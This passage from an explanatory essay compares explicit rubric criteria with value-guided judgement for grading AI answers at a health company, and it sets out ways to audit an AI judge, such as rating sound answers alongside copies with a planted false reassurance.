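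Judgement is useful because it covers cases nobody listed. The value of honesty, for example, covers the false claim about runners, the invented dose of aspirin and falsehoods nobody has thought of yet. Judgement can also resolve conflicts that a simple criterion handles badly. The user with a swollen calf wants to know how to tape it for Sunday's marathon, and a criterion that requires a doctor's visit first would fail any answer that explains the taping. The Model Spec suggests that the model point out consequences the user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user. An answer that clearly warned of a possible clot and then explained the taping would fit that well.

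Neither case settles the matter without evidence about how good the judge is. The table shows what an auditor can still test under each approach:

| Question | Explicit criteria | Judgement guided by values |
|---|---|---|
| Does every goal have something that serves it? | The traceability table shows gaps | Broad values fill every cell, so the table shows little |
| Does every case have a verdict? | A decision table shows gaps | The judge can always decide, so the test can't fail |
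| Does a bad answer beat a better one? | Score both answers | Score both answers |
| Why did an answer lose marks? | The verdicts show it | The judge can explain, but the explanation may not be the real cause |
| Does the judge react to a fault? | Check the verdict on the relevant criterion | Add the fault to sound answers and compare ratings |

Checks on the guideline's text lose most of their value when the guideline relies on judgement. "Act with care" has no missing cases because it applies to every response, just as a rule that scores everything else as zero leaves no case uncovered. Tests on responses therefore become more important, and they have to include faults that the guideline doesn't name, since judgement is supposed to help with those.

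For example, an auditor could take 200 sound answers, add a false reassurance to a copy of each, and have the judge rate the two versions separately. If the rating falls in 150 cases, the judge catches about 75% of these faults, give or take 6 percentage points. The auditor would then repeat the test with other unlisted faults, such as an unsafe dose or failing to ask a necessary question first. It also helps to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's name. If the ratings change, the judge is reacting to something other than the values.

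Failures under a new document can have causes other than the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters. An auditor should therefore test the judge separately from the policy, using written answers whose correct ratings are known.

For the health company, a mix of explicit criteria and an overall rating seems best. The criteria should cover known routes to serious harm, and each should either carry enough weight to matter or be a condition for credit. The overall rating can cover the rest. Somebody should read any answer that scores well on the criteria but badly on the overall rating. If the judge keeps marking down answers that tell users to stop taking blood thinners, the company should write a criterion against that advice, because the next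 judge may not mark them down.
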